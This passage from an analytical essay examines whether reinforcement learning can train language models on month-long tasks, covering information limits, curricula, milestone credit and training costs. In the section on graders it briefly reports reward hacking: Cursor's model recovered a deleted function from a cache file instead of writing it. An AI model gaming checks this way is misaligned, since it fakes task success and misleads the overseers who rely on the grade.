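Ord warns that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less, in pretraining or in reinforcement learning. Partial credit could raise the limit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. He also notes that bits differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

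Patel adds that people learn from much more than the final result. An entrepreneur whose company fails learns from years of observations, and very little from the single fact of failure. A month-long episode would likewise contain many error messages, test results and replies from colleagues. Policy gradient training adjusts the model according to the grade and does not use these as separate training signals. The one-bit limit therefore applies to the grade, and a method that learned from the rest of the episode could exceed it. Patel does not yet see a clear machine equivalent of this kind of learning.

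The number of bits a model receives from reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how much its skill improves. R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 percentage points over 5.3 million episodes, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Ord estimates that pretraining on 10¹³ tokens offers around 4 terabytes.

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether reinforcement learning needs so little information. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains a small add-on. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which could provide at most about 320,000 bits of information. Training an add-on with 3 million parameters reached the same peak performance as training all 8 billion of the model's own. When the researchers trained models to imitate large sets of example answers, small add-ons ran out of capacity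 and learned more slowly.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to 83%. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, since another table in the paper, which takes its starting figures from earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88%. The improvement was clearer after training on harder problems, when the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40% to 50% with 13 parameters, compared with 55% when all the parameters were trained.

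Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how reinforcement learning separates signal from noise. Over many attempts at the same problem, whatever helps the model succeed correlates with the reward, so its effect accumulates, while the effects of irrelevant details tend to cancel out. A model that imitates a worked solution has no reward to separate the two, so it has to learn the wording along with the mathematics.

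Their experiment also supports Ord's point about ceilings. Three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, make 90,000 episodes, but 26 bytes hold only 208 bits. The model retained at most one bit for every 430 episodes, which was enough for most of the improvement.

### Millidge's signal-to-noise account

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, developed a broader version of this explanation in July 2026. He argues that most of the bits in pretraining are noise for any one task, while the few bits in a grade are all signal.

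Millidge compares the effect to a familiar one late in pretraining, when companies reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. Noise then disturbs the model less, and its predictions suddenly improve within hundreds or thousands of updates. He thinks reinforcement learning brings a similar gain in precision, but concentrated on a few tasks. This would also explain why models improve so unevenly, with large gains on the tasks their developers chose and little change elsewhere.

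His first piece of evidence is speed. Reinforcement learning sometimes produces strong gains within ten updates, and it can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand. Pretraining achieves almost nothing in ten updates. The difference is real, but pretraining starts from scratch, while reinforcement learning starts with a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

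Millidge's other evidence is that models learn less by imitating their own successful episodes than by reinforcement learning. He argues that a simple count of bits would predict the opposite, because imitation provides a correction at every token. However, the blog post *sft v rl (2025)* points out that imitating selected successes provides only a constant amount of information per episode, because the model wrote the text itself and the selection adds only that it succeeded. In the simplest policy gradient method, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no comparison between attempts, the first update is identical to imitating the successes. The advantage of current reinforcement learning methods must then come from something else, such as learning from failures or generating fresh episodes after each update. Millidge's observation is therefore consistent with his theory but does little to confirm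 it.

*CEDAR-GRPO (2026)* compared reinforcement learning on correct answers with imitation of artificially generated explanations, using the same models and reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning did better on every held-out task with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. The models had not written the explanations themselves, so the result shows only that correcting a model at every token does not guarantee better learning.

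A more direct test keeps the training method fixed and removes most of the information. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token in it. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the scores for only one or two tokens per answer, about 0.05% of the total. Across nine pairs of teacher and student, this matched or beat full scoring on mathematics in most cases. The best versions kept the tokens on which teacher and student disagreed most. Finding those tokens requires scoring all of them first, so the selection carries information too. But the student improved even when trained on the score of one token chosen at random. These answers ran to a few thousand tokens, and nobody has shown the same for episodes of a million tokens.

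Millidge concedes a large part of the original argument. He agrees that reinforcement learning still provides few bits of information, so it works only when the model needs a small change to succeed and could not teach a model language from scratch. He thinks earlier game-playing systems needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn everything from rewards. Morris and colleagues suspect that training 13 parameters was enough because the model may already have known the mathematics and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

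Ord instead suspects, from the same success, that the shortage of information limits the range of tasks a model can learn more than how well it can learn each one. DeepMind's early systems became superhuman at individual games, but practice at one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and its Go program could not play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out. If reinforcement learning improves models only at the tasks that companies choose, a model could become excellent at month-long software projects but remain poor at other month-long work, which would be a serious obstacle to AGI.

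### Whether less information means slower progress

A large gap in information does not by itself mean that returns diminish faster, as one reader pointed out in a forum reply to Ord. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining for every step of progress, its curve on a graph of performance against the logarithm of computation lies further to the right but has the same slope. Each tenfold increase in computation still improves performance by the same amount. The curve becomes flatter only if information efficiency keeps falling as training goes on.

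Increasing computation can yield less progress if episodes get longer during training. In DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the average episode grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 updates. If episode length rises in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total computation rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation yields only ten times as many episodes. If skill grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes, each tenfold increase in computation would then produce half as much progress as it would at a fixed episode length.

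Ord accepted that a constant gap could not explain a flatter curve and that growing episodes might explain part of it. The reader expected a smaller penalty than Ord had inferred from companies' published results, and suggested that controlling episode length could reduce it. Controlling length is less useful if the aim is to train on longer tasks. Under the earlier assumption, going from 1.5-hour tasks to month-long ones would multiply the tokens per episode by about 110 and reduce the number of episodes within a fixed budget by the same factor.

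### From a ceiling to a cost

Premise 3 is correct for pass/fail grades. The maximum information a grade can provide per token is inversely proportional to episode length, and it is lower still when the model rarely succeeds. Training directly on month-long projects would therefore depend on a base model that already completes some of them, or on a grader that gives credit for intermediate progress.

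How much training AGI would require under this limit also depends on how many episodes a model needs to learn the skill. At 110 million tokens per episode, ten updates at R1-Zero's scale would take about 0.6 trillion tokens, a small fraction of the text used to pretrain a leading model. R1-Zero's full run of 5.3 million episodes would take almost 600 trillion, more than all of pretraining. The full run would use about 1,000 times as many tokens as the ten updates, though both have the same ceiling of one bit per 110 million tokens. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how much of the skill a model already has before its first long episode, and that can't be calculated from information theory.

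## What experiments show about training on longer tasks

Researchers have tested premises 2 and 3 directly, mostly on small models and simulated tasks. Premise 2 implies that a model trained only on short tasks will fail at long ones. Premise 3 implies that training on long tasks will go badly even when each step is as easy as in a short task.

### The same puzzles with more moves

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so a poor result on them could have several causes. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated the effect of length by building tasks in which only the number of actions changes, while the rules and the reasoning behind each decision stay the same. In Sudoku, they set the length by choosing how many cells started empty. They also used Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of each other's way, and WebShop,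 a simulated online store. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and further checks used a 4-billion-parameter model.

Adding steps was enough to destabilize training. The model kept improving on short puzzles, but on long ones its performance collapsed partway through training. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of credit assignment and of finding successful episodes by trial and error.

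Kim and colleagues then reduced the number of steps without changing the puzzles. They let the agent combine several moves into one larger action, such as filling three cells at once, or split the puzzle into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block. Both changes stabilized training and raised success rates. According to WisPaper's summary of the study, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), letting the agent choose how many moves to combine worked better than fixing the number.

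An agent that fills three cells at a time still has to get every cell right, so the improvement suggests that the number of separate decisions was itself an obstacle. In a further check reported by labindex, performance eventually collapsed when the researchers lengthened the horizon again during training.

Experiments outside language modeling support the same conclusion. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested algorithms that learn from a fixed collection of recorded behavior. Many of them stalled well below the best possible performance even with datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size, but shortening the horizon helped.

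### Why each added step lowers the success rate

If a model gets each step right with probability q, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is

success rate = qⁿ

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | effectively 0% |
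| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model with a pass rate of 0.004% needs about 23,000 episodes on average to succeed once, so training can hardly begin. But small improvements in step accuracy help a lot on long tasks, because halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate.

The formula doesn't account for agents that notice and fix their mistakes, which can do better than qⁿ but take longer episodes. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which uses the formula only as an illustration, reports that agents learning Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 15 moves took more and more unnecessary turns as GRPO training went on.

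The formula also assumes that later steps are no harder than earlier ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found in *h1* that they can be much harder. They chained grade-school word problems together and graded only the last answer. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the answer to that sets the length of a letter in the third. Their main model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems.

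| Problems in the chain | Predicted by qⁿ | Before training | After curriculum training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 35% | 59% |
| 3 | 57% | 20% | 38% |
| 4 | 47% | 7% | 19% |
| 5 | 39% | 4% | 10% |

Motwani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to skills that single problems do not exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They add a term for these skills:

chance of being on track after step j = p × σⱼ × chance of being on track after step j − 1

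Here p is the accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is the reliability of everything else the model has to do at that point in the chain. The scores before training imply that σⱼ was between about 0.4 and 0.7, while p was 0.83. The model was therefore less reliable at managing the chain than at the arithmetic. Training on single problems raises p but does little to raise σⱼ, which supports premise 2.

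### Starting with short tasks

The usual remedy is a curriculum, which begins with short tasks and lengthens them as the model improves. Motwani and colleagues trained their model on single problems for 200 updates, then on chains of two problems, and so on up to five.

Three alternatives to the curriculum did much worse. Training on single problems alone raised the score on two-problem chains from 35% to 39% and did not improve scores on longer ones. Training only on five-problem chains did not improve long-chain performance, and neither did training on a random mix of all lengths, even with as much computation as the curriculum.

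Training on shorter chains first helps the model learn from longer ones, because it then solves them more often. The untrained model solved 3.57% of five-problem chains. If every chain had that pass rate, 56% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. After training on chains of up to four problems, the model solved 9.23% of five-problem chains without having trained on any. Under the same assumption, the share of groups with no success would fall to 21%.

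The skill also carried over to other problems. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, though it had trained on nothing harder than chained grade-school problems. It still did better than the original model when both had up to 128 attempts at each problem, which suggests that it had learned something new rather than just become more reliable at finding its old solutions. Motwani and colleagues also found that a company with too few long examples could partly compensate by using more computation to train on short ones.

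A curriculum provably reduces the number of samples needed from exponential in the length of the chain to polynomial. As a simplified example, suppose an untrained model gets each of 20 steps right half the time. It completes the whole chain about once in a million attempts, so training on full-length chains takes millions of episodes before the model has more than a few successes to learn from. A curriculum adds one step at a time. By the time the model reaches step 12, it already does the first 11 reliably, so nearly half of its attempts succeed. Because small errors add up, the model has to learn each step more precisely as the chain grows, but this increases the number of samples only polynomially with the chain's length.

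This fits Jia and colleagues' theory of credit assignment, in which the number of episodes needed depends on how well the model's attempts already cover good behavior. A curriculum keeps that coverage high at every stage.

The argument holds only if there are tasks at every intermediate length, training at one length gives the model a workable pass rate at the next, and the model keeps its earlier skills. Chained word problems meet the first condition by construction, and the experiment supports the other two for chains of up to five problems. These conditions are harder to meet with real projects. Each word problem passes a single number to the next, whereas an early decision in a software project can affect everything built on it. A company also can't easily produce a version of a project that is one step longer than the last.

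Other groups have nonetheless used curricula on more realistic tasks:

- *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents on episodes of up to 128,000 tokens and more than 75 uses of tools. Early in training the agents wasted long episodes, so the researchers first had them learn from a teacher model and then raised the length limit in stages.
- *KLong* (2026) covers tasks too long to fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The model first imitated sections of long demonstrations, then went through reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits.
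- *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that gradually raising the limit on an agent's turns worked better than a fixed long limit, which could make training unstable. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gradual approach reached a 50% success rate using 28% fewer tokens. Beyond a certain limit, which varied by task, longer episodes stopped helping.

A curriculum can also help a model learn tasks at which it almost never succeeds. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learning Sudoku from images went from near zero to 21.9% on the hardest group of puzzles when training focused on puzzles at the edge of its ability. The method requires a reliable grader and a sensible way to sort tasks by difficulty, and open-ended work may have neither.

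### Success beyond the training length

If a curriculum has to continue up to the full length of the final task, a company still has to pay for long episodes. The curriculum could stop at shorter tasks if models succeeded at tasks longer than any they had trained on. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies whether practice on nearby goals can prepare goal-reaching agents for distant ones.

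In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim and colleagues found that language models trained on shorter tasks can also solve longer ones, which is called horizon generalization. WisPaper reports that a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45, or 1.5 to 2.25 times as many. Kim and colleagues write in their lay summary that models "often" succeeded on longer tasks, so success was not universal.

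The qⁿ formula makes this less surprising. A model that fills 99% of cells correctly solves 74% of 30-cell puzzles and 64% of 45-cell puzzles. It needs no new ability for the longer puzzles as long as its accuracy per cell stays the same. But according to WisPaper, the models struggle when a longer puzzle requires a solving technique absent from training.

A model's accuracy per step can fall on tasks longer than those it was trained on. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned four-step workflows perfectly but completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the 16-step ones. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, the model's accuracy after the fourth step was 69% on eight-step tasks and 50% on 16-step tasks. Four further steps at 69% give about a 22% chance of success, close to the 25% observed, and 12 further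 steps at 50% give almost none. Training directly on the longer workflows produced much better results. The model learned by imitating correct actions, so reinforcement learning might generalize differently.

Summaries may help models reason usefully for longer than they did in training. *Reasoning Cache* describes a way of generating text that uses a model's ability to summarize its own reasoning. Models trained this way kept improving their answers at lengths about ten times those used in training. The tenfold figure describes how long a model can usefully think about a problem. It does not transfer directly to project length, because a month-long project also requires the model to get many more things right.

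These experiments weaken premise 2 but don't refute it. A model that could do tasks at most twice as long as those it trained on would still need very long training episodes to prepare for month-long projects.

Researchers who build such models disagree more about how far reinforcement learning generalizes than about whether it does. Patel (2026) asked three of them, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that models might master everything people put into a benchmark or training environment and still not generalize to the real world. He thought this was unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization.

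John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge's scenario and added that progress might stall wherever models have poor judgment or cannot check their own work well enough. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said the answer depends on how far today's combination of transformers (the standard design for language models) and reinforcement learning is from the best possible learner. These are informed opinions about generalization broadly, and they do not include an estimate of how much longer a model's tasks can be than the ones it trained on.

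Millidge's worry gets some support from KellyBench, a test in which agents build forecasting models and use them to bet on a simulated year of Premier League football. In the General Reasoning talk recorded by AI Engineer, Chengxi Taylor presented results in which every leading model lost money on average. Taylor blames the industry's focus on coding and other procedural tasks, which have few acceptable solutions, and argues that a model can succeed at these without learning to search a large space of strategies. Beating a betting market is hard for people too, so the result is better evidence about open-ended work than about task length alone.

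### Credit for partial progress

Several methods address premise 3 by getting more learning out of each episode. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first tested ordinary training by using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that take at most four actions and 53.5% of tasks that take more than seven.

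Between 39% and 47% of episodes reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and GRPO gave them no more reward than episodes that failed completely. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations received positive credit in one episode and negative credit in another, depending on what happened later. Most of the resulting updates canceled out.

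Their method, BEACON, works in three steps:

1. It divides each episode at its milestones, which it detects from changes in the simulated world, such as the agent picking up the right object.
2. It rewards the actions that led to each milestone, with less credit for earlier ones. The credit shrinks by 5% per step, so an action ten steps before the milestone gets about 60% of the full reward.
3. It compares actions within a segment only across episodes that reached the same milestone, then adds this score to the usual one for the whole episode. A later failure therefore does much less damage to the credit for good early work.

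BEACON raised success on the long tasks to 92.9% and the share of usable samples from 23.7% to 82.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, BEACON succeeded on 90.0% of long tasks, compared with 64.7% for GRPO. The smaller model succeeded on only 43% of all tasks when trained to imitate perfect demonstrations, compared with 91.4% when trained with BEACON, so the gain did not come simply from showing the model where the milestones were.

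Milestones account for only part of the improvement over GRPO. Another method, GiGPO, compares actions taken from identical situations in different episodes, and it reached 79.5% on the same long tasks. But GiGPO needs those situations to recur, and Wang and colleagues point out that they recur less often as agents get further into a task.

The number of usable samples rises about 3.5-fold. That would offset a 3.5-fold increase in episode length, but going from 1.5-hour tasks to month-long ones increases episode length about 110-fold. BEACON also relies on the assumption that once an agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. This is reasonable for picking up a cup but less so for software, where two programs can pass the same test even though only one is easy to extend.

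The gap can be much wider on harder problems. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that its method could train on about 95% of episodes, compared with 0.2% under pass/fail rewards. The training episodes were at most about 8,000 tokens long.

Milestones require a task with detectable stages. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to work out the value of individual steps afterward, from the episodes that succeeded. The paper starts from a weakness in GRPO, which compares every step with the same average success rate. Suppose an agent answers questions by searching the web and succeeds half the time. A good search may raise its chance of success to 90%, and a bad one may lower it to 10%. GRPO still compares everything that follows with 50%, so most actions after a good search look better than they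 were. These errors cancel out over enough episodes, but until then they add noise. The paper shows that the extra noise grows with the square of the gap between the average used for comparison and the best one to use, and it found in a search experiment that this gap can widen as agents take more turns.

Jiang and colleagues' method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), identifies actions that appear more often in successful episodes than in episodes generally. Because a model can phrase the same search query in countless ways and may never repeat one, HPO compares actions by meaning. It converts each action and its context into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then scores actions by how near they are to those in successful episodes. Jiang and colleagues report steadier training on several long tasks, and found that a model could learn from these step scores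 even without the final reward. But HPO needs some successful episodes, and a model attempting month-long projects may not have any.

A critic, also called a value function, estimates the chance of success before an episode ends. If its estimate rises from 30% to 45% after an action, the action immediately gets a credit of 0.15. A company could then update the model on the first day of a month-long episode, which would ease both the wait for results and the shortage of grades. AI Engineer's record of the General Reasoning talk describes this technique, known as bootstrapping, as a way to keep training hardware busy.

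Using a critic introduces bias, because the model learns from the critic's errors as well as its correct judgments. A critic that overrates tidy but useless progress reports would teach the model to write them. Jiang and colleagues found that PPO, which uses a critic, stayed stable on long tasks where GRPO collapsed, but learned slowly because the critic had to learn first. Starting the critic from a model that already judges finished work well could shorten that stage, and Ross Taylor of General Reasoning describes doing this in unpublished work at Meta. For work that takes months, training a good starting critic would itself require examples of how such projects turn out.

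### Pass/fail rewards alone

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that much of this machinery is unnecessary. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns. The reward was 1 if the result passed every test and 0 otherwise. In February 2026 the trained model topped the public leaderboard, completing 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of the harder set. It scored more than 50 percentage points higher than the original model.

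Earlier researchers had found that the hardest AppWorld tasks harmed training and had left them out or added partial credit. Pu and colleagues blame the small number of attempts per task. The chance that a group of n attempts includes both a success and a failure, as it must to teach the model anything, is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the pass rate. For a task with a 5% pass rate, the probability is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. The hardest tasks then become the most useful ones, since the model still fails at them after mastering the rest.

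AppWorld has few tasks, so the model had to practice the same ones repeatedly, which tends to narrow its behavior until it stops trying anything new. To counter this, Pu and colleagues not only used larger groups but also used each episode for a single update and penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior. They gave no partial credit, because an agent can pass several tests while following an approach that will never pass them all. A similar method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

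The training took 259,200 episodes and about 2,690 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or around 37 seconds of one chip's time per episode. With so little computation per episode, a company can run many attempts and discard the uninformative ones. Pu and colleagues showed that pass/fail rewards can work on tasks of this length. They did not compare their method with partial credit at equal computation, so it remains unclear whether pass/fail rewards need the least computation.

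Extra attempts become a poor substitute for partial credit as the pass rate falls. Under the same formula, an 80% chance of an informative group takes about 32 attempts at a 5% pass rate, 160 at 1% and 1,600 at 0.1%. If longer tasks also require more compute per attempt, that increase multiplies with the increase in attempts. Premise 3 can therefore be true for month-long projects even though running many attempts overcame the problem on AppWorld.

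### From puzzles to a working week

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The leading companies' models are far more capable, so they probably make fewer errors per step and run into the same difficulties only on longer tasks. Experiments on small models may therefore show how training fails but understate how long tasks can get before it does. The simulations are also unusually convenient, since they restart instantly, grade automatically and often reveal when an agent has made progress.

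The tasks are also short. BEACON's "long" tasks start at eight actions, and *h1* chains five word problems. *Long-MDR*'s episodes reach 128,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a 1.5-hour software task takes a million tokens, and at that rate a 40-hour week of work would take about 27 million, roughly 200 times as many as *Long-MDR*'s longest episodes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats it as an open question whether agents' reliability will scale to much longer tasks.

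A curriculum could in principle extend training from episodes of 128,000 tokens to episodes of 33 million, slightly more than a working week, by doubling the episode length eight times. If each stage used the same number of episodes, half of all the tokens would go to the last stage. A model that could do tasks twice as long as its training tasks could skip that stage and save half the tokens. One that generalized eightfold could skip the last three stages and use about an eighth of the total. Horizon generalization by a fixed factor thus reduces the tokens needed by roughly the same factor, but the total still doubles each time the final task doubles in length.

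## What training on long tasks costs

According to premise 4, training on long tasks would cost more than AI companies can pay. The largest part of the bill is computation:

computation cost = tasks × episodes per task × tokens per episode × price per token

Companies also pay for RL environments and graders, and they have to wait for episodes to finish. The wait needs to be considered separately from spending, because renting more chips does not make an episode end sooner.

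### The price of one task

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that training on a hard software task would cost $10 to $1,000. He put a long episode at $0.10 to $1 and guessed that a company would run 100 to 1,000 episodes per task. He was unsure of the exact numbers.

About two weeks earlier, three writers at Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, had arrived at a higher figure. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started from the $15 per million output tokens that customers paid for xAI's Grok 4, since a company that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell tokens at that price. Episodes on the most advanced training tasks already ran to about 100,000 tokens. Lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. With 64 attempts per task,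 the cost of one training run is

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 = $480 per task

Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. The cost depends heavily on the number of attempts. With 16 attempts per question, as in R1-Zero, a single run would cost $120.

Five runs of 64 attempts make 320 episodes, well within Greenblatt's range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the price of an episode, which is $7.50 in one and at most $1 in Greenblatt's. Greenblatt later explained that his figure is lower because outside developers can easily pay three times what the computation costs the company, and because companies also train on many smaller tasks. He agreed that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks. Token prices also differ widely between models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) lists the standard version of that coding model at $2.50 per million output tokens.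 At that price, a 500,000-token episode would cost $1.25.

One reader told Redwood Research that Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, because a company would want about 10,000 episodes, in 100 updates of 100 episodes each. That count is reasonable for a run on a single task, but companies train on thousands of tasks together, so each task accounts for a small part of a run's episodes. Each of R1-Zero's updates, for example, drew on 32 questions. The reader's figure is more plausible when tasks are scarce, as they were when Pu and colleagues ran 259,200 episodes on AppWorld. Month-long tasks with reliable graders would probably be scarce too.

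### Whether cost rises in proportion to length

A month-long task takes a person 167 times as long as a one-hour task. People disagree about whether an episode of the longer task also costs 167 times as much, and the evidence comes from testing finished agents rather than from training them.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) uses a METR chart of how an agent's time horizon grows with its budget for each task. Ord divided the budget by the time horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is as much as a human software engineer costs. o3 reached $350 an hour at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours. If hourly costs kept rising like this, a month-long episode (167 working hours) would cost far more than 167 times as much as a one-hour episode. Ord cautioned that METR had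 only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models.

A reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …* (2026), argues that Ord's method inflates the hourly cost. An agent's measured time horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks. The budget must cover those tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter time horizon. The reply uses the cost of individual attempts and finds that GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29. Across successive leading models, a successful attempt near the model's 50% time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge. That share did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

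The reply has the better evidence, since it covers more models and uses the cost of actual attempts. It supports the view that cost is roughly proportional to task length for tasks of up to a few hours. However, the successful attempts may have cost less than the failed ones, and a company training a model pays for both. Including failures raised the cost for three of OpenAI's early reasoning models and changed it little for most others. Nobody has comparable data for month-long tasks.

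Limited chip memory is also a reason to expect costs to rise faster than episode length. To produce each token, a language model uses data about every earlier token in its context, which is stored in the chips' memory. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) explains that the available memory divided by the average episode length limits how many episodes can run at once. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) If memory is the bottleneck, doubling episode length halves the number running at once and doubles the time each one takes, so each episode costs about four times as much.

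Companies can avoid this by keeping the context short. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes training a model to summarize its work whenever it runs out of context and continue from the summary, repeatedly if necessary. Cursor reports that the model maintains its accuracy as context length varies. Capping the context stops the cost per token from rising, so the total cost grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, but the model loses whatever its summaries leave out.

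### Idle chips and discarded episodes

Reinforcement learning also uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining does. One group of chips typically generates episodes while another updates the model, and each group can sit idle while it waits for the other.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If pretraining runs at 25% of peak and reinforcement learning at 10%, each operation costs 2.5 times as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

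Chen and colleagues trained open models on software tasks in four experiments, and the chips that updated the model sat idle for between 30% and 74% of the time. In one experiment, those chips reached 10.5% of peak speed while working alongside three times as many chips that generated episodes. The researchers started more episodes than they needed and discarded 60% of them, mostly to avoid waiting for the slowest. In another experiment, one episode lasted 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. In a third, the model succeeded on every attempt at 55% of the tasks, so it learned nothing from those tasks.

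These experiments used open-source software, and the leading companies may do better with their own. But longer episodes make the problem worse for everyone, because the gap between a typical episode and the slowest one can grow from minutes to days.

### RL environments and graders

Erdil and colleagues used their calculation to argue that companies should pay more for tasks. If training on a task costs $2,400, a company that pays $100 for a badly made one saves little and may waste the computation. They predicted that companies would soon spend a few thousand dollars per task and rely more on experts who build tasks by hand. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it would benefit if companies agreed. Greenblatt broadly agreed but expected environments to cost about a tenth as much as the computation. He argued that companies already know how to buy more chips but would find it hard to increase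 spending on environments quickly and still spend the money well.

In early 2026, Barber and Denain collected information for Epoch AI from 18 people at AI companies and environment makers. Several said that a task cost roughly $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 for especially complex software work. A replica of a website cost about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack about $300,000, but one replica can support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive rights made a deal four to five times as expensive. Prices for the best tasks have since risen. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (Xu Chao, 2026), a Chinese report on a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, gives five-figure prices for high-quality software tasks. Mechanize's prediction was therefore too high for a typical task in early 2026 and too low for the best ones a few months later.

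Estimates of total spending vary more. The news site The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Xu's report puts AI companies' data budgets for 2026 above $10 billion, but those budgets probably cover much more than environments.

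Barber and Denain's interviewees said quality control, rather than money, was the main obstacle to making more tasks. Graders need many rounds of testing to prevent reward hacking. While training Composer 2.5, for example, Cursor found that the model had recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

Quality control gets more expensive as tasks get longer. Interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and its maker needs a person to solve it to find out. A month-long task takes a month of skilled work to solve, which costs $16,700 at $100 an hour, Greenblatt's figure for a decent software engineer. Solving 10,000 such tasks costs $167 million and takes more than 800 years of labor, though many people could share the work.

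Companies can produce short tasks much more cheaply. SWE-rebench, an automated project, started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and turned 21,336 of them into tasks (Kourabi and Patel, 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*). DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. GitHub is a less promising source of month-long tasks, because few single code changes represent a month of work.

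### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an episode on a one-hour task costs $1, that cost is proportional to task length, and that a company runs 1,000 episodes on each of 10,000 tasks.

| Task length | Human working hours | Cost per episode | Cost per task | Total for 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | $1 | $1,000 | $10 million |
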